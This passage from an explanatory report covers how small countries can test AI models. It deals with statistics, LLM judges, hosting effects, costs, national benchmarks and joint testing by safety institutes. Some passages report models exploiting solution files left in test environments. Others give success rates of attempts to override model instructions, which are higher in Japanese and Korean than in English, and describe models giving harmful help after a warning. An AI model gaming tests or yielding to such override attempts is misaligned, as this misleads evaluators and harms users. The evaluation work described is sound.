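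This split is expensive for a small country, because it leaves fewer questions for the final score. The standard error in the kettle example came from a general formula. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times as large. For a score of 70 per cent on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, and the margin is about 4 points either way. If the team keeps only a quarter of the questions for the final score, n falls to 125 and the margin doubles to about 8 points. The model's true accuracy could then plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 78 per cent. A quarter of a 200-question test is only 50 questions, with a margin of nearly 13 points, which is too wide to distinguish most competing products.

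The country would need 2,000 questions in all to keep the 4-point margin with a quarter of them. The additional 1,500 would cost USD 5-10 million at the price per question estimated for the hypothetical French medical test.

In a footnote, the Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and explains that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. For example, a very large test doesn't need to devote 70-80 per cent of its questions to tuning. The same reasoning is even more useful for a small test. If 100 questions are enough to choose a prompt, a 500-question test leaves 400 for scoring, and the margin is about 4.5 points. The team could also tune its prompts on a similar public test and save nearly all the national questions for the final score.

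Asking a model the same questions repeatedly is a poor substitute for writing more questions. NIST's *New Report*, on a statistical paper known as AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repetition can make the estimate for the fixed set as precise as the team likes, but it helps less with the estimate for the wider population, which is what a ministry usually wants to know.

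Suppose that two thirds of the variance in the 70 per cent score comes from differences between questions and one third from the model's inconsistency on the same question. Asking 125 questions five times each would reduce the margin from 8.0 to 6.9 points, and no number of repeats would bring it below 6.6. Asking 500 different questions once each would take fewer answers and reduce the margin to 4 points.

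Repeating questions also lets a team check whether a model fails on the same tasks each time. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who ran 14 frontier models five times on each task argue that accuracy hides unreliability. A model that always fails the same 30 per cent of tasks is easier to manage than one that fails a different 30 per cent each time, because a ministry can send the known problem cases to a human. The researchers wanted NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mostly as a matter of balancing cost against uncertainty. They call their evidence preliminary and draw it from only a few benchmarks, but a country that plans to let software act unsupervised has good reason to follow their recommendation.

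Comparisons between models need the same care. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95 per cent interval of 74 to 89 per cent. (These figures match the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the simple formula, which gives 76 to 90.) The institute warns that a rival with 87 correct answers may not be better. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, however. Both models answered the same questions, so the team can count those that only one model got right. The evidence for the rival is strongest if it got everything right that the first model did and four more. Even that is weak evidence, because if two equally good models differed on four questions, all four would favour the same model one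 time in eight.

### Checking the judge

An LLM judge can grade thousands of written answers overnight, but its errors may be systematic. For example, a judge that mistakes cautious answers for refusals will make every cautious model look less helpful. The Network therefore requires a check against human grades on a representative sample. The sample should include answers from every model in the comparison, since a judge that is lenient towards one model's style would distort the ranking. It should also include every language in the test, because joint tests by national institutes have found judge errors in Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu.

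Suppose that lawyers grade 200 answers, passing 140 and failing 60. The judge passes 130 of the 140 good answers and 20 of the 60 bad ones. It agrees with the lawyers on 170 answers, or 85 per cent, which sounds reassuring. But two graders who passed answers at random at these rates would agree on 60 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

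(0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.63

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Two lawyers should grade the same sample independently, so that the team knows how often they agree. If they agree only 85 per cent of the time, the rubric may need more work than the judge does.

The judge in this example passes 75 per cent of the answers and the lawyers pass 70 per cent, so its pass rate is 5 points too high. The Network mentions prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form applies that correction to a larger set. If the judge passes 75 per cent of 2,000 further answers to different questions, the corrected score is 70 per cent. The correction also has sampling error, and the corrected score's margin of error is about 5.7 points. The lawyers' 200 grades alone would have given a margin of 6.4 points, so adding this judge's grades narrows it only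 slightly. If the judge's grades differed from the lawyers' on only 5 per cent of answers, with equal errors in both directions, the margin would fall to about 3.7 points. Where possible, it is simpler to use questions whose answers an ordinary program can check.

### The same model on different hosts

A team that lacks the hardware to run a large open-weight model can rent access from a hosting company. Hosts don't all run the same model in the same way. Some store its parameters at lower precision (quantisation), which saves memory but may reduce accuracy. Hosts may also use different inference engines (the software that runs the model) or set lower limits on input length. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that a limit on input length works as a threshold, so a model may handle every short question well but be unable to accept a long legal file.

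*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On AIME 2025, a mathematics test, scores ranged from 41.5 to 51.0 per cent. The paper also gives a gap of 12.5 points, which doesn't match these figures. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the range amounts to about three questions. The comparison by precision is more convincing. The six versions with reduced precision scored on average 9 points lower on AIME 2025 than the thirteen at full precision, and 5.5 points lower on MATH-500, which has 500 questions. Gao, Wang and Yu are all affiliated with a company, OpenMesh AI, as well as with universities.

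Software alone can have a similar effect. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open-weight models with several inference engines, keeping the hardware, weights, prompts and numerical precision constant. The largest gap was for a small reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, which scored 78.5 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems with the reference software and 61.9 per cent with an engine called Ollama. For another model on the same problems, the scores from all the engines were within a tenth of a point of each other. The differences came partly from default settings that a team can correct and partly from tiny rounding differences, which can change one word early in an answer and so alter everything after it. The choice of engine also affected safety results, with the success rate of attempts to bypass one model's safeguards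 varying by 8.9 points.

A low score for a foreign model may therefore reflect a cheap host. To catch this, the Network recommends checking that results on the exploratory set are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores. The exploratory set has only two to five questions, so this check can detect only a gross failure. Even with five questions, each answer moves the score by 20 points. Running a few hundred questions from a public test of mathematics or programming is a better check. Gao and colleagues found that easy general-knowledge tests did not reveal the damage from reduced precision. For its final results, a ministry should test the exact host and version it intends to buy.

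### Running the test and finding the mistakes

The Network advises teams to begin with small runs and fix any problems before paying for the full test. They should number each version of their code and save every question, answer and judge's grade, along with the model version, host and settings, because an average score alone will be of little use if a company disputes it a year later.

Teams also have to read the transcripts, especially those of failed or strange runs. A reader could quickly have told whether GPT-3.5 Turbo's very low Amharic score came from wrong answers or from replies in a form the program couldn't read. In more complex tests, a model may find solution files left in the test environment. Teams can guard against such shortcuts by cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it and running the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They can also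 use a language model to scan many transcripts for cheating or refusals, but they have to check the scanner against human readers, just as they check a judge.

The answer key may be wrong too. When the Princeton researchers removed known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, nearly all the models scored better at predicting their own success, because the faulty key had marked some confident, correct answers as failures.

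### What a run costs

The computing cost of a run is

questions × trials × tokens per answer × price per token

where a token is a word or part of a word. Take 500 questions with five trials each. At 2,000 tokens per answer, the run uses 5 million tokens, and at 20,000 tokens, which is plausible for a model that reasons at length, it uses 50 million. Gao and colleagues found prices of USD 0.20-0.65 per million tokens for gpt-oss-120B in the first half of 2026. The shorter run would then cost USD 1-3 and the longer one USD 10-33.

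These prices assume three input tokens for each output token. Output tokens cost more, and a reasoning test uses mostly output tokens, so the estimate for the longer run may be too low. Gao and colleagues also calculated a cost of USD 0.006-0.030 per correct answer on their own tests. At 70 per cent accuracy, 2,500 answers would include 1,750 correct ones, which would cost about USD 11-53. Closed frontier models cost more, but even at an assumed USD 15 per million tokens, the longer run would cost only USD 750. Tuning and an LLM judge would add to the cost without changing its order of magnitude.

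Human labor costs far more. If two lawyers spend ten minutes apiece on each of the 200 answers in the judge's validation sample, they need about 67 hours. At an assumed USD 60 an hour, that comes to about USD 4,000, several times the price of the most expensive run above, not including the cost of writing the questions.

The hardware a team needs depends on how it accesses the model. An ordinary computer is enough to test a model through an interface. Pape and colleagues tested open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters on a single Nvidia H100, a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the largest of these models takes up 60 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters would need 25 H100s just to hold those parameters, so a small team would normally have to rent access to one from a hosting company.

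The Network sets no minimum size for a team. Three researchers did the study of inference engines, and three or four people could plausibly run a national test: an engineer, a specialist in the subject, somebody who understands statistics, and part-time graders. Inspect, which AISI has offered free since May 2024, saves them a good deal of programming, and a companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, a British evaluation organisation, replaced its own system with Inspect after a three-month trial, because some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build.

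In June 2026 AISI added an Engineering Playbook, a guide to the infrastructure it had developed over two years. Its five parts cover writing tests, isolating untrusted code, managing connections to model providers, giving researchers a place to work, and running the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. AISI intends it for individual researchers and new institutes, and a small team can adopt one part without the others. A consumer agency that tests chatbots through a public interface would need little beyond the parts on writing tests and managing connections to providers.

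### Where to begin when money is short

The Network does not say which steps a team with few resources should put first, and refers readers to an article in *Science*. That article, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), deals instead with the burden that European law may place on developers. It argues that a regulator may fairly demand a costly test only if the test is realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and rigorous, and no cheaper test would give equally good information. The test's cost must also not clearly outweigh its benefit.

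Their advice also applies to evaluators with small budgets. A team should begin with cheap tests in which failure is informative, and move to more demanding ones if the results are unclear, if the model scores near the maximum or if it appears more dangerous than expected. In their example, a team testing a model's ability to find software flaws starts with HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that can't exploit the flaw even with this help is unlikely to succeed in reality, but success is only a weak sign of danger. The team would then move on to BountyBench, which imitates the work of security experts more closely, or to CyberGym, which has many more realistic cases and appears to be the most expensive.

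Stopping after a model fails an easy test is a sound way to save money only if the model really lacks the ability being tested. It may instead have failed because of a bad prompt, a poor hosting service or a refusal, in which case the team should have continued. The team therefore needs to do some elicitation and look at the transcripts even at the cheapest stage.

According to AISI's summary, France's national institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to establish first who will use the result and which findings would change what happens next. If the consumer agency would reject any chatbot that scored below 80 per cent, it can stop testing when a first run of 100 questions gives 45 per cent, but it needs more questions if that run gives 78 per cent.

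### Reporting, and what the guidance leaves out

The team should report what it tested, why and how, which version and settings it used, and the margin of error. The Canadian institute adds that evaluators should disclose any ties to the developer. It favours openness by default but would withhold dangerous material, methods of bypassing safeguards, and a large part of the test questions. It considers a small held-out portion too little because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. The Network's members also agreed, in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. The agency might write "the chatbot gave correct advice in about seven cases out of ten, with a margin of 4 points", and then give the technical details.

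The Network's guidance leaves out much of what a government wants to know. It excludes red-teaming, so a team can't learn from it how to test whether safeguards withstand attack. It also excludes agents, meaning systems that use tools and take many steps on their own. Most of its practices apply to agents, but it refers evaluators elsewhere for the additional problems, and the Network's members plan to turn to agents next. Expert assessments, tests of how a model tends to behave, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results are also excluded, so a team that has measured 70 per cent will find no advice on whether that is good enough for a public website.

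The guidance also does not deal mainly with finished applications. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people encounter both the features and the risks of AI through applications built on top of models. A chatbot with an outdated copy of the consumer law will give bad advice no matter how well its model scored.

The Network doesn't explain how to build a test, which is its most awkward omission for countries without frontier developers. Public benchmarks will not cover every country's guarantee law, so a ministry may have to write its own questions. NIST began to address this in August 2026 with another draft, AI 200-2. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft sets out a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's own objectives.

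## Tests built on one country's language, law and administration

Several countries have written their own test questions. Singapore's test of legal advice is the most detailed example of how these tests work and what they can find.

### Legal advice in Singapore

SG-LegalClarify, published on 12 November 2026, tests whether AI models can apply Singapore law to a person's circumstances. Its owners are the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the state agency that develops and regulates Singapore's digital and media industries, and Scale AI, an American company that sells AI evaluation and training data. According to Scale AI (2026), the project began with an agreement the two made in April.

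Singapore's law grew out of English common law, so a model trained mostly on foreign material will get much of it right but make mistakes where it differs from English law. *SG-LegalCite* (2026), a separate test of how well systems find precedents, notes that only domestic precedents bind Singapore's courts, while foreign ones are persuasive. A chatbot could therefore mislead a user about Singapore's law even when it cites a real English judgment and describes it accurately.

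Most legal tests supply all the facts, but people asking for advice seldom do. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) gives the example of a driver caught speeding on an expressway who asks what the penalty will be. The answer depends on the type of vehicle, the speed and the driver's existing demerit points, so a chatbot that names a penalty without asking about these may well be wrong.

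Lawyers wrote 1,100 questions in ten areas of law, including employment, property and family law. They left necessary information out of 760 questions and paired each of these with a version that includes it. This makes 1,860 scenarios, 760 incomplete and 1,100 complete. In an incomplete scenario, the model can request the missing facts from a simulated user. Comparing a model's answers to the two versions of a question should show whether it failed because it lacked the legal knowledge or because it didn't request the missing facts.

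Experts also wrote 12,546 grading criteria, about seven per scenario. These cover whether the model identifies the legal issue, recalls the right rule, applies it to the facts and reaches the correct conclusion. Lawyers call this scheme IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion). *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which has 1,042 questions, uses it for its longest reference answers. In Singapore, a panel of three language models grades the answers. Scale and IMDA chose the panel by comparing models' grades with those of human experts.

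Without web search, the 19 models tested met an average of 53.8 per cent of the mandatory criteria, and the best model met 69.8 per cent. With web search, the average rose to 63.0 per cent and the best model met 77.8 per cent. Recalling rules remained a weakness even with web search, as models met only 56.5 per cent of the criteria for it. This is surprising because search should help most with that task.

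These figures reflect criteria met, not cases solved, so a model that spots the issue and recalls most of the rule but reaches the wrong conclusion still meets many of the criteria. *NitiBench+* (2026) grades models on Thai law using the Thai Bar Council's harsher scale for legal essays. An answer with the wrong outcome gets at most 4 marks out of 10, however good its reasoning, and one with the right outcome but unusable reasoning gets at most 1. The same answers could get quite different scores, and perhaps a different ranking, under the two schemes.

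### Knowing when to ask

Without web search, models asked no clarifying question in about 39 per cent of the incomplete scenarios and asked an unnecessary one in about 28 per cent of the complete scenarios. Given the test's mix of scenarios, they asked in roughly 460 cases where they needed to and 310 where they didn't. A model that always asked would never miss an incomplete scenario, but it would needlessly question every user who had already given enough information.

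When facts were missing, models asked for an average of only 39 per cent of those the experts considered relevant. If that average counts cases where the model asked nothing as zero, models covered a little under two thirds of the relevant facts when they did ask.

Some of this may be default behaviour that a buyer can change with an instruction. *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese test of civil law consultations, found that models might skip clarification and go straight to a verdict. It changed the prompt to require a question, so that it could measure how well models ask separately from whether they ask unprompted. LegalOne-8B, a specialised legal model, was relatively good at detecting omissions but worse than most general models at asking useful questions. An agency that told its chatbot to ask before answering would still have to check that it asked about the right things.

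Complete information did not guarantee a correct answer either. When a model asked about every missing fact in the Singapore trials with web search, it reached the correct conclusion in 55.6 per cent of trials, an incorrect one in 32.1 per cent and no conclusion in 12.3 per cent. These trials are not a random sample, because a model can more easily ask for everything when only one fact is missing. The success rate might be lower if models also asked for every fact in the harder cases.

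Sehwag's announcement leaves out some of what the International Network's guidance recommends, including margins of error and a human baseline. Without the baseline, it is unclear how the best model compares with a practising lawyer. The announcement also doesn't report separate scores for the paired versions, although those scores would show how much of the problem lies in gathering facts. Scale has a commercial interest in finding that models need more evaluation and better data. That is no reason to dismiss its figures, but outsiders can't check them until Scale releases the public subset of questions it promised.

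### Translated questions and local ones

Hiring lawyers to write 1,100 questions is expensive, and many countries translate an existing test instead. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, object that translation changes a test's language but not its subject matter. They note that the Korean and Turkish versions of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, are built entirely from those countries' own licensing tests or school curricula, while Japan's version combines translated and original questions.

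INCLUDE is the largest attempt to build a multilingual test without translation. Researchers led by the Swiss university EPFL, with the Canadian AI company Cohere's research arm as a partner, collected more than 197,000 multiple-choice questions from local academic, professional and occupational exams in 44 languages. EPFL's *Beyond translation* illustrates the reason with a hypothetical user who asks a chatbot in Greek about local traffic rules and gets a reply in fluent Greek that follows UK law. Translated tests can miss this error, because the reply would get full marks on a British driving question translated into Greek along with its answer key.

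Models did worse on regional history than on world history within the same language, so poor command of the language can't fully explain their weaker results. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did best, averaging about 77 per cent. Models generally did well in French and Spanish but poorly in Armenian, Greek and Urdu, especially on cultural and professional topics.

Comparisons between languages are less reliable, because each language has its own exams. A low score in Armenian may mean that models know little about Armenia or that the Armenian exams are harder. Translated questions keep the difficulty roughly constant, so Uhura could compare GPT-4's performance in English and Hausa. A ministry has good reason to translate a test if it wants to know whether a model understands the national language as well as it understands English, but it needs local questions to find out whether the model can advise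 citizens.

Local questions have their own problems. Old exam papers may be online, and so in the training data. The answer key may also favour one side of a dispute. EPFL's researchers give the example of why Alexander the Great burned Persepolis. A Greek account might explain it as revenge for Xerxes' invasion of Greece and a Persian one as contempt for Persian culture, but a multiple-choice test can mark only one answer correct.

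Metric AI Lab's *ArmBench-LLM 1.0* (2026) shows how a national ranking can help a buyer. The non-commercial group tested models on translated questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, as well as Armenian university exams and tasks such as summarising and correcting grammar. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came first with 0.635, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with 0.617. Running the test cost USD 3.28 with Gemini 3 Flash and USD 160.20 with GPT-5.2 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash also beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro, which ranks higher on global leaderboards. But Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of all the models on Armenian history, so the order depends on the mix of tasks. The lab used one simple prompt for every model and left out two recent versions of Claude because they were unreliable during testing.

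### Broad coverage and thin samples

Some tests aim to cover as many languages or tasks as possible. Germany's development ministry and its aid agency GIZ built the AI Language Proficiency Monitor with the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence to track models in up to 200 languages, most of them spoken outside Germany, and to guide public investment. According to Slator's *German Gov-Backed AI Benchmark Tracks Large Language Models in 200 Languages*, the monitor uses popular public datasets, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, and updates its leaderboard daily.

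The monitor's developers call it a prototype, and it uses only ten examples for each combination of model, task and language. If a model gets seven of them right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy is roughly 40 to 89 per cent. An average over many languages is far more precise, so the monitor may be able to show that a model is generally weak in African languages. But a ministry in Niger can't use it to determine which of two models is better at answering questions in Hausa. Companies, public bodies and charities that gave the developers feedback liked the coverage but doubted that academic tests reflect real use.

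V-Bench tests models in one language, Vietnamese, with more than 40,000 questions and tasks. The AI research centre of VinUniversity, a private university in Hanoi, runs it on a non-profit basis. *V-Bench launched to measure AI performance in Vietnamese* (2026), a report by Vietnam's state broadcaster, VOV, describes tests of regional dialects, culture, safety and public services, as well as tasks that a model must plan and carry out in several steps. The university has released results for 15 models, though the report gives no scores. Eighteen experts reviewed the material, an average of more than 2,200 items each if every item had one reviewer. An independent check of a few hundred answers would therefore be worthwhile before anyone used V-Bench to choose a product.

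A regional test suite lets neighbouring countries share its cost. SEA-HELM comes from AI Singapore, a government-funded research programme that also develops the SEA-LION family of models. Dalerci and colleagues describe the suite as covering five South-East Asian languages, with tests of language, culture and safety. An organisation that builds models and writes the test for them knows the region's languages well, but it should let another organisation run the comparison.

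### Choosing a model for German offices

MÖVE compares language models for the German public administration. Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that prints Germany's passports, owns it. Dalerci and colleagues, who work there, observe that public bodies often choose a model because it has been in the news, or because it is German and they assume it handles German better. More than a million of the country's 5.4 million public employees are expected to retire by 2030, so these choices will affect a growing share of the work.

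The first full evaluation tested 39 models on summarising documents, answering questions about a text and extracting its main topics. The material included court decisions, ministry publications and legal questions. Bundesdruckerei keeps its own datasets private to limit contamination. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Highest-scoring model | Score | Other models statistically level with it |
|---|---|---|---|
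| Summarising | Mistral Large 3 | 0.780 | 0 |
| Answering questions | Mistral Large 2.1 | 0.704 | 15 |
| Extracting topics | Gemma2 9B | 0.671 | 6 |

The French company Mistral leads on two tasks, but an office that needs a model to answer questions could choose any of 16 based on price or security. Google's Gemma2 9B is small enough to run on modest hardware. A European origin does not guarantee good German. EuroLLM 1.7B, a small model built for European languages, wrote fewer than half of its summaries in German when asked to.

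Bundesdruckerei also compares models on energy use and on how much their developers disclose. Mistral Large 3 scores 0.010 higher than GPT-4o Mini but, by Bundesdruckerei's estimate, uses 27 times as much energy per summary. That estimate depends on a guess at GPT-4o Mini's size, which OpenAI has not published. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were the only closed models of undisclosed size in the evaluation, and both date from 2024, so the table doesn't show how the closed frontier models of 2026 would perform. Bundesdruckerei's *MÖVE-Benchmark geht online* (2026), the July launch announcement, puts the number of models at more than 50.

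Dalerci and colleagues also tested their own benchmark, which few others do, by ranking the models once with public datasets alone and once with the private ones added. The two rankings were similar overall, with correlations of 0.91 for summarising and 0.88 for answering questions. Even so, 12 of the 39 models moved by at least five places for summarising and 16 did for answering questions, where four of the top ten also changed.

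The correlations suggest that public German-language tests already provide most of the ranking. The researchers support the view that local material reveals strengths and weaknesses that public tests miss by showing that most models' scores changed by more than chance would explain. This is weaker evidence than the correlations, because scores would also change if the private documents were harder for every model. In summarising, models averaged about 0.67 across the two private sets together and 0.71 across the two public ones, though one private set was easier than one of the public ones. Small random differences can also move a model several places when many models are nearly level.

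Small local datasets also make a ranking less precise. In its question-answering score, MÖVE gives equal weight to a public set of 4,710 questions and two private sets of 129 and 72. Weighting the sets by size would cut the number of models tied with the leader from 16 to 4, but the private questions would then count for only about 4 per cent of the score. Bundesdruckerei kept equal weights to preserve the influence of its local material. Writing several hundred more local questions would be better than either weighting.

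Results also depend on which LLM is the judge. Dalerci and colleagues had three models from different companies grade the same 200 answers and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa. Agreement reached 0.67, the usual minimum, on only one of five measures, and the lowest score was 0.42. The disagreements were systematic. On whether an answer stayed faithful to its source, GPT-4o Mini was the strictest judge in 90 per cent of cases because it required the source to state each claim outright, while Llama 3.3 accepted reasonable inferences. Human graders often agree no better on such questions. An office that needs literal accuracy may prefer the strict judge, but it should know which judge produced the ranking.

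### Missing scores in India

National comparisons often rely on scores that developers publish, but many developers publish none. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, whose lead author is an Indian government official, looked for public results from the 12 organisations that India's AI programme supports. Only two had published scores in the eight areas it covered, and of those only Sarvam AI had published widely. No Indian model in the study had a public score in cybersecurity, image understanding, video understanding or scientific research.

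The study warns that missing results do not necessarily mean a lack of ability. A model may be unreleased, or its developer may have run a test without publishing the result. Even Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had the best score on one hard programming test, SWE-bench Pro, is missing from three others because Anthropic published no results on them.

A missing score is still weak evidence that a model did not excel, since a developer with an excellent score would usually announce it. Where developers of Indian and foreign models published results on the same test, the Indian model scored clearly lower. On BrowseComp, which tests finding information on the web, Sarvam's larger model scored 49.5, compared with 77.1 for Inkling, a foreign model in the study's mid-sized group, and 91.2 for Kimi K3. The study calls this the only test with results from all three groups, but its tables include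 two more. Sarvam's model also scored lower on a set of graduate-level science questions (78.7 against 87.2 and 94.1) and on Humanity's Last Exam with tools (11.2 against 46.0 and 64.7). The developers reported these figures themselves, and their test conditions may have differed.

The gap is most awkward for Indian languages, where national tests should be most useful. India has several such tests, but developers report on different ones. Sarvam's smaller model has scores on IndiVibe and MILU, its larger model only on IndiVibe, and a rival model, Krutrim-2, on BharatBench. A ministry can't use these results to rank the models. The study proposes that developers who receive public computing power should have to report on a common set of tests, disclose how they ran the tests, and let outsiders repeat some of them. That would cost little compared with the computing. The state could also run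 the tests itself, so that developers couldn't choose among them.

### Elections, offensive content and bias

National safety tests are less developed than knowledge tests. The closest thing to a safety test on election material is part of MÖVE. It uses Wahl-O-Mat, a website run by the German civic education agency where voters compare their views with the parties' official answers to a list of political propositions. In *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict whether the party agreed, disagreed or was neutral for 4,788 of those answers, from 64 parties over four federal elections.

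The best models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o Mini, were right 67.1 per cent of the time, and the best European model 64.5 per cent. Answering "agree" every time would have scored 47.5 per cent. The test measured what models could recall, including the positions of tiny parties on issues from 2013. A voter information service that was wrong about a third of the time would be unacceptable, but a sensible service would give the model the parties' answers. The results show that an office shouldn't rely on a model's memory for such questions, but the test did not measure how well the same models would do with the documents.

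Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, tests for harmful content that depends on local language and culture. In GovTech's *Responsible AI Benchmark*, models receive prompts from RabakBench, a collection of harmful requests written for Singapore, while acting as a general chatbot, a careers adviser, a physics tutor or a writer of job advertisements. The score is the percentage of requests they refuse. Testing several roles is useful because a model may refuse fewer harmful requests when its instructions concern physics homework. Like any refusal test, it also needs harmless requests, including some in Singaporean slang.

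The agency also tests whether models abstain when they lack the information to answer. It took 331 questions and answers from four government policy documents, removed the relevant answer from the material given to the model, and told the model to cite a source or reply that it didn't know. A judge checked whether the model had abstained and graded the factual accuracy of any answer it gave. The score guide in GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench* puts the top third at 61 per cent or more, so a model could be in the top third and still do poorly on a large share of the questions. This test is more useful than a general safety score for an office that answers citizens from official documents.

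An earlier exercise used people instead of fixed prompts. In November and December 2024, IMDA and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence had more than 350 participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries look for cultural bias in four models, one of them SEA-LION. Participants wrote in English and in a language they spoke at home, and asked questions that regular users might ask, without trying to provoke the model. Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* reports that, compared with English, the models did significantly worse in every language except Hindi and Chinese. The size of the difference is uncertain, because people who ask their own questions don't ask the same ones in each language and may notice an insult more readily in their mother tongue. But the failures participants flagged were real, and a translated list of American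 stereotypes would probably have missed many of them.

The harm from such failures depends on what people do with the answers, which none of these tests measured. A Singaporean driver who gets the wrong speeding penalty from a chatbot may lose nothing, because the official notice will give the right one. A dismissed worker who gets the wrong deadline for filing a claim may lose it, but without the chatbot, a worker who can't afford a lawyer might never have known there was a claim to make.

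## Joint testing by national institutes, and who controls it

Countries can also share the work of testing. Members of the International Network have published reports on three joint exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The purpose of all three was to improve testing methods, so the reports are more useful for learning what can go wrong in a test than for finding out which model is best. No report on a fourth exercise had been published by October 2026, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of who designs and runs such tests.

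### One model, three institutes

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same public benchmarks. They knew the best models already scored near the maximum on some of these benchmarks, but they wanted to find out whether three teams would get the same result.

At first the three countries' scores did not match. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's score was 89.9 per cent, Britain's 94.8 and America's 96.4. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024) describes how the teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how each program picked out the final answer from the model's text and how much room the model had to reason. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

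The teams deliberately gave the same model different prompts on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the passage doesn't answer. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent longer on the instructions and got 82.7. The scores differ by more than nine points, though none of them is wrong. A buyer who compared the British team's score for one product with the American team's score for a rival could easily choose the worse product.

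The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the worked examples in the prompts were all in English, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Harmful requests in ten languages

Native speakers had a larger part in the second exercise, which *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Of the 699 prompts in the full English set, 251 were attempts to make the model override its instructions, and the rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The members produced more than 6,000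 new translations. A third model judged the answers before speakers of each language graded them, and the published scores use the human grades.

On average, the graders accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's, but the report doesn't identify which model was which. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 points of those in English. The models were weakest against attempts to override their instructions, especially outside English. In Japan's analysis, such attacks on one model succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. The Korean team examined 127 cases in which the same attack succeeded in Korean or English but not both. The attack succeeded in Korean in 98 cases and in English in 29, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

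English was not always safer. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best-scoring language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

Translation sometimes changed what a question tested. The Canadian team graded the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt involved infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the request was no longer harmful there.

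The judge disagreed with the human graders on more than 5 per cent of answers in six languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9 per cent) and Telugu (15.0 per cent). Most often, the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained the practical requirements and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge passed this answer, but the human grader failed it.

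A judge can agree with human graders on most answers and still miss many of the harmful ones. Japan published a full breakdown for the 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property, which produced 800 answers from the two models. The human graders rejected 111 of these. The judge accepted 59 of those and rejected none that the humans had accepted, so it agreed with them on 741 of the 800 answers (93 per cent) but missed more than half of the harmful ones. The Japanese graders could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which may have made their grades closer to the judge's.

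A smaller strand of the exercise, led by the UK, covered cybersecurity. It tested Mistral Large ten times on each of 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean and each of 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark. This time the members agreed on prompts and software in advance. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says this saved time they would otherwise have spent reconciling results, as they had after the pilot.

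### Agents that leak data, commit fraud or hack

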